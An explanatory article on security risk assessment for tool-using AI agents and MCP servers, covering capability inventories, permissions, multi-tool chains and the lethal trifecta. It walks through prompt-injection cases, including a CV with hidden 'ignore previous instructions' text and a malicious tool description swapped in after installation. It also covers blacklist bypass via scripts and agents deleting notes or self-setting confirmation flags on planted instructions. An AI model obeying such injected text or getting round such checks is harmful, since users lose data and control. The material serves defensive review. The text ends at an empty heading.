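# Security risk assessment for tool-using AI agents: capabilities, exposure and exploitability

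## How AI agents use tools and what a security review asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing actions and reading the results. A model alone only produces text. To read a file, run a command or send an email, it needs a tool, which is a function the agent can call. A security risk assessment works out what harm could come through those tools, who could cause it, and how good the evidence is. Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security and still applies. The new difficulty is that a language model decides which tool to run and with what inputs, and almost any text the model reads can influence that decision.

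Developers used to connect models to tools piecemeal. According to Hou, Zhao and colleagues' *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), this changed in 2023, when OpenAI introduced function calling, a structured way for a model to request a call to an outside service. Plugin stores and agent frameworks followed, but each had its own interface, so developers kept rebuilding the same connections. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to the programs that offer tools, called MCP servers. The main MCP development kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version. Automated builds inflate such counts, but the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also treats MCP as the de facto standard.

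### One tool call

The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates a tool call with a weather lookup. The agent's software first requests a list of tools from a server. For each tool, the server returns a name (here `get_weather`), a plain-language description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a parameter schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. This tool needs one input, a city name or zip code. The agent's software adds all of this to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output.

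Suppose a user then asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the question to the tool's description, chooses `get_weather`, and fills in "New York" as the location. So far it has only produced text. The agent's software reads that text and sends the call to the server, where the handler, the code behind the tool, looks up the weather. The result, 72°F and partly cloudy, is added to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

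The model doesn't need to see the handler and normally doesn't. It chooses a tool based on the name, description and schema, all written by the tool's author, and the protocol cannot ensure that the description matches the handler's code. A tool called `get_weather` could copy the user's files while also returning a forecast. The specification allows tools to carry annotations, which are optional labels describing their behavior, but requires client software to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A reviewer can read the description to judge what the model is likely to do, but has to read the handler to know what the tool will do.

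Errors are returned to the model through the same loop. If a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the model receives the error message and can correct the date and try again. Similarly, when a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model copies into the next call. Text produced by one tool thus becomes input to another.

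MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them without a person choosing each one. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the software show the inputs before sending them, but an application can ignore these recommendations. The NSA paper adds that some products have no proper way of recording approvals, and that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without triggering a new request. A reviewer therefore has to check the approval step in the product itself.

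### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three roles. The host is the application that the person uses, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server offers the tools. The client is a connector inside the host that connects to exactly one server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code connects to a server run by Sentry and to another that reads local files, and creates a separate client for each. The host then merges the tools from every server into one list for the model.

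Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this separation. This keeps the programs apart but does much less to separate their descriptions and results, which sit side by side in the model's context. The NSA paper recounts a demonstration that exploited this gap. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server never touched the WhatsApp server, but used its tool description to manipulate the agent into exposing the user's messages. To avoid notice, it showed a harmless description at installation and swapped in the malicious one after its second use.

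Where a server runs changes who can reach it. A host launches a local server as a child process on the same machine, and the two exchange messages through that process's standard input and output, an arrangement MCP calls stdio. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that a local server runs under the user's identity and can access the user's files and settings, but nobody can connect to it from another network.

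A remote server is a web service that clients reach over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use, and one server typically serves many clients. The handler runs on the operator's machine, with whatever access the operator gave it. MCP makes authentication optional, so some remote servers answer anybody who finds the address. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial for security testers, notes that such a server "accepts requests from any client that can send them". An attacker who can reach one can therefore call the handler directly and choose the arguments, without using an AI agent or fooling a model.

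### Skills

Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts. In the open format that Agent Skills documents, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. The folder can also contain code, reference documents and templates. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions into context and follows them, opening other files or running code as needed.

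Anthropic developed the skill format, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for working with PDF files. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses a command-line tool to read SKILL.md, then reads a second file about filling in forms, and can then run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context, which saves space but also means that the agent may run code the model has never read.

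An MCP server brings its own handlers, whereas a skill mostly brings text and code for the agent to use with tools it already has. What a skill can do therefore depends heavily on which agent installs it. The same folder might do very little in an agent that cannot run commands but a great deal in one that can. The author of a malicious skill also doesn't need a trick to get text into the model's context as instructions, because skills are designed to do that. Anthropic warns that such a skill could direct Claude to send data out, and advises anyone installing a skill from a less-trusted source to read every bundled file first.

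### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the conversation. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in something the agent will read later, and may have no access to the agent.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates indirect prompt injection with a hiring example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's data as one run of text, and may follow instructions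 in either.

The problem of mixing commands with data is older than language models. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

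Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for current language models, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions, labelling outside content as data, or trying to detect attacks. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can keep rewording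 the instruction.

Outside text can reach an agent with tools at several points in the loop. Web pages and emails arrive as tool results, while tool descriptions arrive before the user has asked for anything. Even a local server that no outsider can connect to will run with arguments shaped by an outsider if the model calling it has just read that outsider's email. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a high-privilege component tricked into acting for someone with lower privileges. He advises designers to assume the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

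That rule is sensible for deciding which tools to attach to a model, but it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is to succeed. Testing is the only way to find out whether a particular model follows a particular hidden instruction, since that depends on the model, the wording and the software around it.

### The four questions

A security review of an agent therefore has several things to establish, and it helps to ask about them separately:

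1. What can the tools do? A tool's capability is the most it can do, given its code and the permissions it runs with.
2. Who can influence them? Exposure covers everyone who can call a tool or affect its inputs, and the route by which they do it.
3. Does that influence break a security boundary? A boundary is a limit on who may do what, which the system is supposed to enforce. A flaw that lets someone cross one is a vulnerability.
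4. What has anyone demonstrated? An alert from a scanner is a finding, a report of a possible problem, until somebody reproduces the effect. Exploitability is a matter of whether an attacker with stated access can produce the harm under stated conditions.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to another, but people often assume it does, usually when they infer a vulnerability from a frightening capability. Suppose a tester can repeatedly crash an MCP server built with one of the project's official development kits by sending it a malformed message. If the server is local, only the client that started it can send the message, and that client could have shut the server down anyway. The crash is real but breaks no security boundary, so Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* tells people to report it as an ordinary bug. If the faulty code is also reachable over a remote connection,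 the report stays within the policy's scope. A stranger might then be able to use the same crash to cut off everyone who uses the server.

An agent that reads incoming email and has a tool for running commands can do nearly anything that the user's account can do. Any stranger can put text in front of the model by sending an email, and running a command at a stranger's request would plainly cross a security boundary. But nobody has demonstrated an attack on the agent until a tester sends it an email requesting a command and sees the command run.

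## Capability: what a single tool can execute, read and change

The command tool in that example is a concern even before anyone attacks the agent, because of what it could do. A tool's capability is an upper bound on its effects, so it depends on the worst call the tool would carry out, however rare. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes a tool as destructive if even one possible call would permanently destroy data, contact somebody, make a payment or execute any command it is given. A clean-up tool that has only deleted temporary files still qualifies if its code would accept any other path.

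Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, formalise the idea for file access. E(t, a) is the set of effects of calling tool t with inputs a, where each effect is a file paired with "read" or "write". The tool's file capability is the union of E(t, a) over every input the handler accepts. Huang, Tang and colleagues take the union over only the inputs an attacker can steer, call the result Reach(t), and compare it with B(t; d), the access that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. If Reach(t) contains anything outside B(t; d), an attacker can get access that nobody meant to grant. All these sets depend on the deployment, so the same code can have different capabilities on two machines.

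### Building the inventory

A capability inventory is a table in which a reviewer fills in one row per tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, a tool found in a public server with the description "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database."

The reviewer first needs the full list of tools, either from the server or from the source code. Querying the server is quicker, but with a local server it means running unknown code, which should be done on an isolated test machine. Searching only for tools that look dangerous cannot replace the full list. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged tools by telltale verbs, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. When they listed every tool in 40 code repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

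Next, the reviewer matches each tool to its handler, the code that carries out the tool's work. Python servers register tools in at least four ways, and the handler is often not on the line that registers the tool. Here the handler is the function `query_data`, which takes a single input, `sql`.

The next step is to trace what the handler does. This one passes the `sql` text to the database and commits the result, which makes any change permanent. Most handlers take longer to trace. The automated checker that Shi and colleagues built follows calls into a project's own helper functions, up to three levels down, and separately records sensitive operations such as web requests. Even a trace like this can miss what happens inside an outside library. In Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control system, the `git_add` tool passed a list of files to an outside library, which would read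 files from outside the repository. Huang, Tang and colleagues found the library call by reading the code, but had to run the server to confirm that the files' contents could reach the client through a second tool.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) lists four kinds of resource that servers use, which can serve as columns of the inventory: files, memory, the network, and system resources such as processes. These categories describe what the code accesses, but they are too coarse to distinguish calls by their consequences. For example, sending an email and looking up the weather both count as network use. A reviewer also wants to know whether a call changes a database, contacts a person or spends money.

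The reviewer then notes which inputs are unrestricted. The salaries tool accepts any SQL, so it can look up one salary or delete the whole table. If it used a fixed query with a parameter for the employee number, it could only look up one employee at a time. File paths, web addresses, email recipients and shell commands need the same scrutiny, as does any code meant to restrict them. The reference MCP server for files once checked only that a path began with the allowed folder's path, so permission for `/work/app` would also have covered `/work/app-secrets`.

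The last entry is the permissions the handler runs with. If the salaries server logs in to its database with a read-only account, the worst it can do to the data is reveal everything that account can read. If the same code logs in as the database's owner, it can destroy every table.

### Effective permissions

A tool's effective permissions are those left after all the limits on its process apply. The user account determines which files it can open. Credentials extend its reach to other systems, sometimes much further than the task needs. The NSA paper gives the example of the GitHub server, which users grant blanket access, so its tools may be able to read and write all of a user's repositories, including private ones. A container (an isolated environment with its own view of the file system) and rules on outbound network traffic can reduce this reach.

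Huang, Tang and colleagues point out that the host's approval prompt controls whether a call goes ahead, but the server process can still open any file the user could.

The example in the table is a simple tool that reads or writes whatever path it receives, with no checks of its own. The table compares what the tool can do under the user's ordinary account with what it can do inside a container that holds only the project folder. The tool can read and change that folder.

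| Attempted call | User's account, no container | Container with the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the user's private SSH key | Succeeds | Fails, because the file isn't there |
| Add a line to the terminal's startup file | Succeeds, and the line runs when the user next opens a terminal | Fails |
| Replace one of the computer's operating-system files | Fails without administrator rights | Fails |
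| Edit the project's build script | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The startup file is the most worrying row because a tool that can only write files can use it to run commands. The container prevents this, but the tool can still edit the build script. If the user later runs the script outside the container, any malicious edit runs with the user's full permissions. Making the folder read-only would prevent such edits, but it would also stop the coding assistant from writing code.

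A reviewer can test whether such limits work. Huang, Tang and colleagues plant a fake credential outside the folder a tool should need, then make three runs. A malicious request must retrieve the credential without a sandbox, an ordinary request must work inside the sandbox, and the malicious request must fail when repeated inside the sandbox. With an old version of `git_add`, the repeated request ended in a permission error. The researchers confirmed 150 cases this way, 14 of them using other evidence, such as a changed file. They counted only cases that passed all three runs, so the result is not a success rate for sandboxes, but it does show that tighter permissions can stop an attack on a real tool and leave ordinary use intact.

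The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the permissions its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which inputs are allowed and how much data the tool returns. In practice, however, an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). One technical reason is that a language model can take on almost any job, whereas an ordinary program does a known one, so nobody knows in advance what a session will require.

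Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends giving an access token few permissions, called scopes, at first and adding more only when they are needed. This limits what someone can do with a stolen token. But the same guidance includes a fallback in which the client requests every scope the server supports if the server doesn't specify the ones it wants.

An administrator who wants to grant only the permissions a task requires may find more than one set that qualifies. Two sets can each be just enough for the task without either containing the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds this in 29.8–33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google's services. Someone then has to decide which operations they would rather expose, and official severity levels don't settle the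 choice. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and one that reaches 11.

### Declared and actual behavior

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so it can't take account of anything a description leaves out. Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare description and code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description at all and 1,907, or 9.93%, had one that didn't match the code. They found at least one mismatch in 35% of the servers. The numbers look sound, since the researchers checked 200 of the flagged tools by hand and agreed with the language model on 192.

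Many of the mismatches are more disappointing than dangerous. In the largest group, 35.4% of the total, the code does less than the description claims. This is a security problem when the missing part is a safeguard. Nothing in the salaries tool's code corresponds to the word "safely" in its description. Another tool was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but placed it immediately. In a further 24.8% of mismatches, the code has side effects that the description omits. A tool for converting a "local" PDF file uploaded it to an outside service, and one that was meant only to repeat a message added the server's secret key to the reply.

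Tool authors can also declare a tool's behavior through MCP annotations, which are optional labels that mark it as, for instance, read-only or destructive. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes and interact with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found no labels on 26% of them, or on 47.2% after excluding one prolific publisher. Only 3.1% of tools declared a destructive operation.

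The 3.1% figure is the share of tools labelled destructive. The share that are actually destructive may be higher, because Trofimov and Novikov read the labels without calling the tools or examining their code. Yao and colleagues examined the code of a different sample and estimate that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43–88%) have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step. More labels would not help much at present, because 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and development kits whose code they traced treat a tool the same way whether or not it has a destructive label.

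Written security warnings are even rarer. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found security guidance in 7.00% of tool descriptions and 1.83% of parameter descriptions. An inventory should therefore list declared and actual behavior in separate columns, with actual behavior taken from the code.

### An audit of over-privileged tools

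*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that automates much of this slow manual work. Its static analysis searches source code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns from a rulebook, without running the code. For example, it counts a Python call that starts another program as evidence of command execution. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in a sandbox and sends hostile inputs to the tools, while a monitor in the operating system records programs started, files opened and network connections made.

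The program then calculates a risk score, which is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the program's confidence that capability i is present, and wᵢ is the weight for its severity. The result corresponds to a level from low to critical and comes with advice, such as giving the server access only to the folders it needs. Despite its name, the score measures capability rather than risk, because the sum doesn't include who can reach the tool or whether the tool needs the capability to do its job.

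In the first of three tests, the researchers ran static analysis on a malicious tool they had written themselves. It found all three planted capabilities and gave the tool a score of 42.5 out of 100, a medium risk. They then tried MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, and the program detected 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but that covers only samples with explicit signs of a capability. The program rated 92.3% of the benchmark as low risk, with an average score of 9.96, so a low score is not evidence that a tool is harmless.

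The third test used nine servers that a security company had made vulnerable on purpose.

| Server's flaw or function | Language | Static score | Sandbox score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia lookup | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Runs malicious code | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
| Exposes secrets | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
| Five others | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 each |

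Static analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, while the sandbox runs caught all nine. Because this analyzer doesn't support JavaScript, the seven misses are little evidence about static analysis in general, and they inflate the apparent benefit of the sandbox. The paper reports an average score increase of 36.2 points, but its server-by-server figures average 52.2. For the two Python servers, the increase is under 20.

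The five identical scores are a bigger problem because these servers have quite different flaws. Two are open to indirect prompt injection, one has malicious tools, one imitates another server's name, and one relies on outdated packages, which aren't a capability at all. A plausible explanation is that the monitor was recording what any JavaScript server does when it starts, such as opening files. Running a few harmless servers would have tested this, but the study had none. Its nine servers are enough to show that sandbox monitoring can work regardless of programming language, but not how often it would raise a false alarm, whether a higher score means a more capable server, or whether the program detected the flaw that each server was built to have.

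A more basic limitation is that a sandbox run also records only what the server did with the inputs it received. This gives a lower bound on capability, while a reviewer wants the upper bound. If a handler deletes files only when it receives a particular value or has real credentials, a test may never trigger the deletion. Reviewers still need to read the code, and they can use the sandbox to check their reading.

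### Whether an inventory only causes alarm

People who build agents reasonably object that an inventory will make every useful agent look dangerous, because tools are useful for what they can do. Use is also shifting towards more powerful tools. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that act directly on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Of the 4,806 servers that Huang, Tang and colleagues sorted, 44.3% could work with files. These included 787 (16.4% of the total) that weren't file servers, but the researchers call this only a coarse signal, since many programs store data for ordinary reasons. People would soon ignore a reviewer who raised an alarm over each of these servers.

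The usual argument for an inventory is that it bounds the damage if the other defenses fail. This matters because those defenses are often missing. Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 hosts and development kits they examined have no approval step by default, and they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. They also tested what happens without such steps. A user asked an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. One of five low-cost models never deleted the second note, but the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. In some runs the server required a confirmation flag, which the models often set themselves.

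In that experiment, the tool could only delete notes from a list, so only notes could be lost. This limit holds however the attacker words the instruction, and it doesn't rely on the model's restraint, which can fail. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been sufficient.

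The complaint is valid when capability is used to trigger warnings. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of having every host ask for approval unless a tool's labels marked it as safe. Across pairings of 25 applications with destructive tools, the share that run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that had looked destructive and weren't, the share of pairings that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many prompts tend to click through them.

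Removing permissions that a tool's job never needed takes nothing away from its user. An inventory is most useful for finding tools that can do more than their jobs require. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email summarizer that can also send and delete messages. The summarizer only needs to read them. Whether a tool for running commands is a flaw in itself is a separate question, which depends on the boundaries around it.

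## Combined capability: what tools can do in sequence

Some of those boundaries hold against each tool alone but fail when an agent uses two tools in order. For example, a server might have one tool that runs shell commands and another that writes files. The command tool refuses any command that contains a blacklisted word, such as the one for deleting files. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, describe a way around this. An attacker has the file tool write a script that contains the forbidden command, then has the command tool run the script. This works because the blacklist applies only to the text of the command, which now just names the script.

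A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which one call supplies or prepares what a later call uses. A reviewer who fills in one inventory row per tool can easily miss these chains. For example, the file tool's row lists creating files, and the command tool's row lists running any command that isn't forbidden. Both entries look right if the machine stays the same. But creating a file changes the machine, so the command tool can do more after the file tool has run than before.

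### Why a call graph shows no link

Many programs that trace data through ordinary software rely on a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. If one function reads a web form and passes the text to another that queries a database, the call graph links the two, and the tracing program can follow the text from the form to the database.

In the example, neither tool calls the other, so even a call graph built from all the source code shows no link between them. An analyst has to reconstruct that link separately. The model decides at run time to use one tool and then the other, and the data travels between them through a file. In other chains, it travels through a database, an open browser page or the conversation itself.

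Vulnerabilities that involve a chain of tools seem to be common. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a testing program that found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agent applications, and 82.74% of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The program is designed to look for chains, which partly explains the high share.

### How SCAN-MCP finds chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a program that reconstructs the missing links within a single server. It uses language models to propose possible links and ordinary code to discard many of the bad ones.

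SCAN-MCP first matches each tool to its handler. A model proposes a handler, and the program accepts it only if the function is at the stated place in the project's own code and the surrounding code connects it to the tool. The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It could not determine a handler for 10.7% of the tools and excluded them from the later steps.

Next, the program extracts a slice of code for each tool, containing the handler and the project functions it calls, directly or indirectly. The program records calls to outside libraries but doesn't examine the libraries' code.

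A model then summarizes each slice and labels its sources and sinks. A source is a point where outside data enters the program, and a sink is a sensitive operation the data may reach. The file tool's source is the text the caller supplies, and its sink is the operation that writes a file. The command tool's source is the command, and its sink is the operation that runs it.

In the next step, which call-graph analysis lacks, a model answers two yes-or-no questions about every ordered pair of tools (A, B). The first is whether A's output or side effects could feed B, for instance through a file, which Zha and colleagues call dataflow. The second is whether A could set up a condition that B needs, which they call enablement. The program keeps a link from A to B if either answer is yes. The order matters because, for example, a script has to exist before a command can run it.

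A server with n tools has n(n−1) ordered pairs, since any of the n tools can come first and any of the other n−1 can follow. Nine tools give 72 pairs, and 22 tools give 462. Checking every pair is manageable because most servers have fewer than ten tools, and even 462 pairs cost only about 19 cents to check at the price Zha and colleagues measured. Longer sequences are a bigger problem, because 22 tools can form 185,262 sequences of two, three or four different tools. SCAN-MCP therefore builds longer sequences only from pairs that the model did not reject. In a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected the pair in 79% of its 9,871 judgments.

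The program then traces paths through the remaining links and keeps those that pass a set of fixed checks:

- The first tool accepts untrusted input.
- The last tool has a sink that can affect the server or expose something to the network.
- Every link has at least one yes, and at least one link in the path carries data.
- No tool appears twice, and the path has at most three links, which means at most four tools.

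For each surviving path, a model drafts an attack and describes its expected effect so that a person can try to reproduce it. The full run produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) were chains. Nobody has tested most of them, so the 31% is the share of chains in SCAN-MCP's output, not an estimate of how common such flaws are. In the sample of 100 servers, the researchers tested every report and confirmed 19 of the 20 chains.

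They also ran the program with parts switched off. Without the pair questions, it reported no chains and confirmed as many single-tool flaws as before. Without the filters that check the model's evidence, it reported 96 chains, of which 27 worked. The filters had removed 68 reports that the researchers couldn't confirm, but also eight working chains, so a server may have chains even if the full program reports none.

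### The upload chain and the control test

Another chain that SCAN-MCP found uses only tools that do ordinary jobs. The server controls a web browser and has tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks the button for choosing a file, and calls the upload tool with the path of a sensitive file on the user's machine. Opening the page and clicking the button determine who receives the upload, although they seem to affect only the browser. When the researchers ran the sequence in a sandbox, the file arrived at the attacker's address.

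Zha and colleagues tested whether the earlier steps in such chains matter by comparing each of the 19 confirmed chains with its last tool alone, using the same clean starting state and attacker privileges. They gave the last tool valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The encoded inputs matter because if encoding a forbidden command is enough to get it past the command tool's blacklist, an attacker doesn't need to write a script first. The last tool alone reproduced the effect in 0 of 19 cases.

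This is good evidence that the chains need more than one tool, though the test is stricter for some chains than for others. The last tool in a chain like the upload one is almost certain to fail alone, because a browser in a clean state has no hostile page open to receive the file. In a chain like the blacklist one, the last tool could have succeeded alone but didn't, although a cleverer input than the researchers tried might still get through.

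The evidence is also narrow. The 19 chains come from only nine servers. The sample includes no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 30.9% of the chain reports in the full run. The testers called the tools themselves, so they showed what the tools can do in sequence, but not that a hidden instruction could get a model to call them in that order.

SCAN-MCP also does not look for chains that cross servers, even though a host merges the tools from all its servers into one list. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case, first reported by Snyk Labs, in which one server fetches web pages and another converts files to Markdown. A hidden instruction on a web page gets the agent to read a local file through the second server and send the contents out through the first, though each call looks valid by itself.

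Most tool chains that steal data probably span more than one server. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested tools from 1,360 servers for three abilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. They confirmed at least one of these abilities in 370 servers, but all three in only two servers.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

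Most people who connect a few servers to an agent will never analyze their code, and sometimes they can't. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 16% of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry were remote services with no published code. Coarser rules depend only on what kinds of tool an agent has.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

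In that case, one server supplied all three parts. Willison argues that MCP makes it easy to combine them by accident because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and that no vendor can protect users from the resulting combination. He advises users to avoid it entirely.

Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that outbound communication is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. A hidden instruction can still reach the model and spoil its answer, but there are fewer ways for it to send data out.

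Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned the trifecta into a broader design limit. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

In Meta's main example, a spam message tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. A developer can remove the assistant's exposure to untrusted input (property A) by letting it read mail only from trusted senders. Running it somewhere with no sensitive data removes its access to such data (B). The developer can remove its ability to send mail freely (C) by restricting it to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

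The limit applies within a session, and a new session starts with an empty context. An agent can also change which two of the three properties it has partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently give up outbound communication before it gains that access. An agent that needs all three properties at once must have human approval or another reliable check.

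Human approval may be a weak substitute for removing a property. Willison reports a 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated alternative to these prompts, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Meta also notes that a design that follows the rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

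### Toxic-flow analysis

Toxic-flow analysis automates this kind of check. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced it, arguing that an agent may use any combination of its tools, so a reviewer has to consider every subset of them, or about 4.2 million subsets for 22 tools. The analysis represents the possible sequences as a graph and labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then scores the sequences that would lead to a security violation.

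Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two such flows. A data-leak flow needs a tool that brings in untrusted content, one that exposes private data and one that can send information to an attacker, which together make up the trifecta. A destructive flow needs only a tool that brings in untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. A single tool can fill every role in either flow.

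The scanner that applies these definitions is now Snyk's *Agent Scan*. It finds the servers a user has set up on a machine and collects the names and descriptions of their tools. It can therefore cover combinations across servers, which SCAN-MCP leaves out, but it assesses a tool only by its declared behavior.

### What these rules flag too often

Useful agents often trigger these rules. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the inbox and sends replies has the whole trifecta because its job requires it. So does an agent with one unrestricted command tool, which can download a page, read a file and upload it. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 487 tools that bring in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that send data out. Picking one for each role gives more than 37 million combinations, all of which meet the definition of the trifecta.

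Zhao and colleagues attacked ten of these combinations, running each attack ten times in the code editor Cursor with automatic execution switched on. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most vulnerable combination leaked in eight of its ten runs. The one that never leaked joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to steer between tools with so little in common. This is plausible, but ten failed runs with one combination are weak evidence for it.

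The choice of model made a bigger difference. The researchers also tested one combination in five applications with three styles of hidden instruction, using three models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did in 75 runs each, although the trifecta gives the same warning for all three.

Newer models also resist attacks well. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode for Anthropic, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. Willison is still doubtful, partly because a malicious software package could pass for a routine setup step. Earlier research also gives reason for caution. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defenses by repeatedly adjusting their attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the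 defenses, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero. A trifecta warning is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a current model, though it is much better evidence of what the user would lose in a successful attack.

Reading tools' descriptions instead of testing them adds false alarms. Zhao and colleagues identified 5,666 potentially risky tools from their descriptions but confirmed only 1,062 by running them. The gap overstates the number of false alarms, because about 30% of the servers needed credentials that were hard to get, and others didn't run reliably.

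Zhang and colleagues built a program that looks for tools vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. It deliberately over-flags some tools by keeping any route for outside text that the code might plausibly contain, even though the real code might remove or change the text. As a result, it missed only one of the 95 vulnerable tools that testing confirmed.

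### What they miss

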